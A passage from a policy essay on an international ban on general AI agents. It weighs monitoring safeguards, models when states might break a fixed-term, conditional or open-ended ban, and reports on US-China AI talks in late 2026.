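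Safeguards could limit abuse of the monitoring. Several governments could control it jointly, the law could confine it to AI, and inspectors could publish what they do. Military and intelligence sites could have more automatic monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. Better chips might eventually report what they are doing without revealing their owners' secrets. Scher and colleagues rely on an estimate that such chips would take two to five years to develop.

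Extending the monitoring would be politically harder for elected governments than for those that already watch their citizens closely. An elected government might face court cases and angry voters every time the rules reached smaller computers. Democracies might therefore be the first to give up enforcement at home, even if they still wanted the ban.

The objection is strongest against a permanent ban. A ban of ten or twenty years might end before inspectors had to watch ordinary computers, particularly if limits on research slowed the trend. So the case for accepting the intrusion depends heavily on when the ban would end.

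### A date, a condition or no end

Scher and colleagues' agreement has no end date, but the council would call a review conference every three years. They suggest lifting the restrictions once scientists have spent years successfully solving problems of alignment, or making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Experts would also have to agree that the methods work, and governments would need strong controls on misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to build the new systems. Leaders could add their own conditions, for instance on unemployment or the concentration of power.

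One advantage of a fixed end date over an open-ended ban is that a state that wants a general agent can wait and build one legally. In the worked example, the best time for an illegal breakout was around year 11. Because the government discounted each year's delay by 10 per cent, that breakout was worth about 23 at the start of the ban. A legal project worth 100 is a better choice only if the ban ends within about 14 years. If the state expects only half that value because everyone else will start on the same day, the ban has to end within about seven and a half years.

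A 20-year halt like the one in *A Narrow Path* would be too long to persuade a state to wait. Even if the state expects the whole prize, the right to build a general agent in 20 years has a value of only 12 at the start, and the state would do better to break out about halfway through. A ban short enough to keep it waiting would give researchers less time than Tegmark or ControlAI wants.

If the restrictions had a fixed expiry date, every state would spend the last years preparing for it. States could train engineers and build data centres the agreement allowed, much as critics of the Iran nuclear deal expected Iran to prepare for its expiry dates. A government that feared a rival might then start restricted AI work a few months early.

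Tying the ban's end to safety conditions makes its end date uncertain. Suppose scientists have a 5 per cent chance each year of meeting the conditions, and that the state could then legally build a general agent and gain its full value. This would delay the most profitable time to break the ban by only about seven months, but the ban would have a better than 40 per cent chance of ending lawfully before the state was ready to break it.

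A safety condition would also give ambitious governments a reason to fund safety research, because meeting it would be the quickest legal way to build the banned systems. But each advance in safety would also make a secret project look safer, so the temptation to cheat might be greatest shortly before the ban was due to end. Someone would also have to decide when scientists had met the conditions. If the United States and China both had to agree, whichever was behind could refuse indefinitely. An independent scientific panel would be harder to accuse of stalling, though neither government may be willing to let one decide.

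An agreement with no end date removes the common deadline, but a government can still wait for enforcement to weaken, as Saddam did. Such an agreement is also harder to negotiate, if Fearon is right that states bargain harder over terms they expect to live with for longer.

A condition seems best for governments that support the ban because they fear general agents, since it ends the restriction when the reason for it has gone. A government that wants the advantages of such agents will care much more about whether others can still stop it. None of the three endings would do much to restrain that government once others could no longer stop it.

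### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, whose agreement all this would need, have begun to talk about AI, but not about a ban. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that they held their first AI dialogue in September 2026. Later that month Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington, where he and President Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

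The next round was due in November. On November 10 Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, as *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

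Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without a human involved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) adds that they promised basic guardrails for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it. The report gives little detail, and agreeing to set guardrails is still far from agreeing on what they should be.

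EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that at the same meeting Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold AI back. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that American companies had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The administration had tightened its chip controls days before the summit.

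Washington is therefore still trying to extend its lead, while the drafts address what should replace it. Xi's position looks more favourable to an agreement, but he has given up little for it so far. A country that is behind has an interest in rules that slow the country ahead, and Beijing has not offered to open its data centres to American inspectors. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

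The talks do resemble the first steps of a longer process. Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to sign their agreement at once. They describe a possible path that starts with joint declarations and confidence-building measures, and they list hotlines between American and Chinese officials among the things governments could set up now. They would also have both countries promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and banks. An incident channel could give officials some practice in sharing bad news, but it would carry only what each government chose to report, so it would not reveal a secret project.
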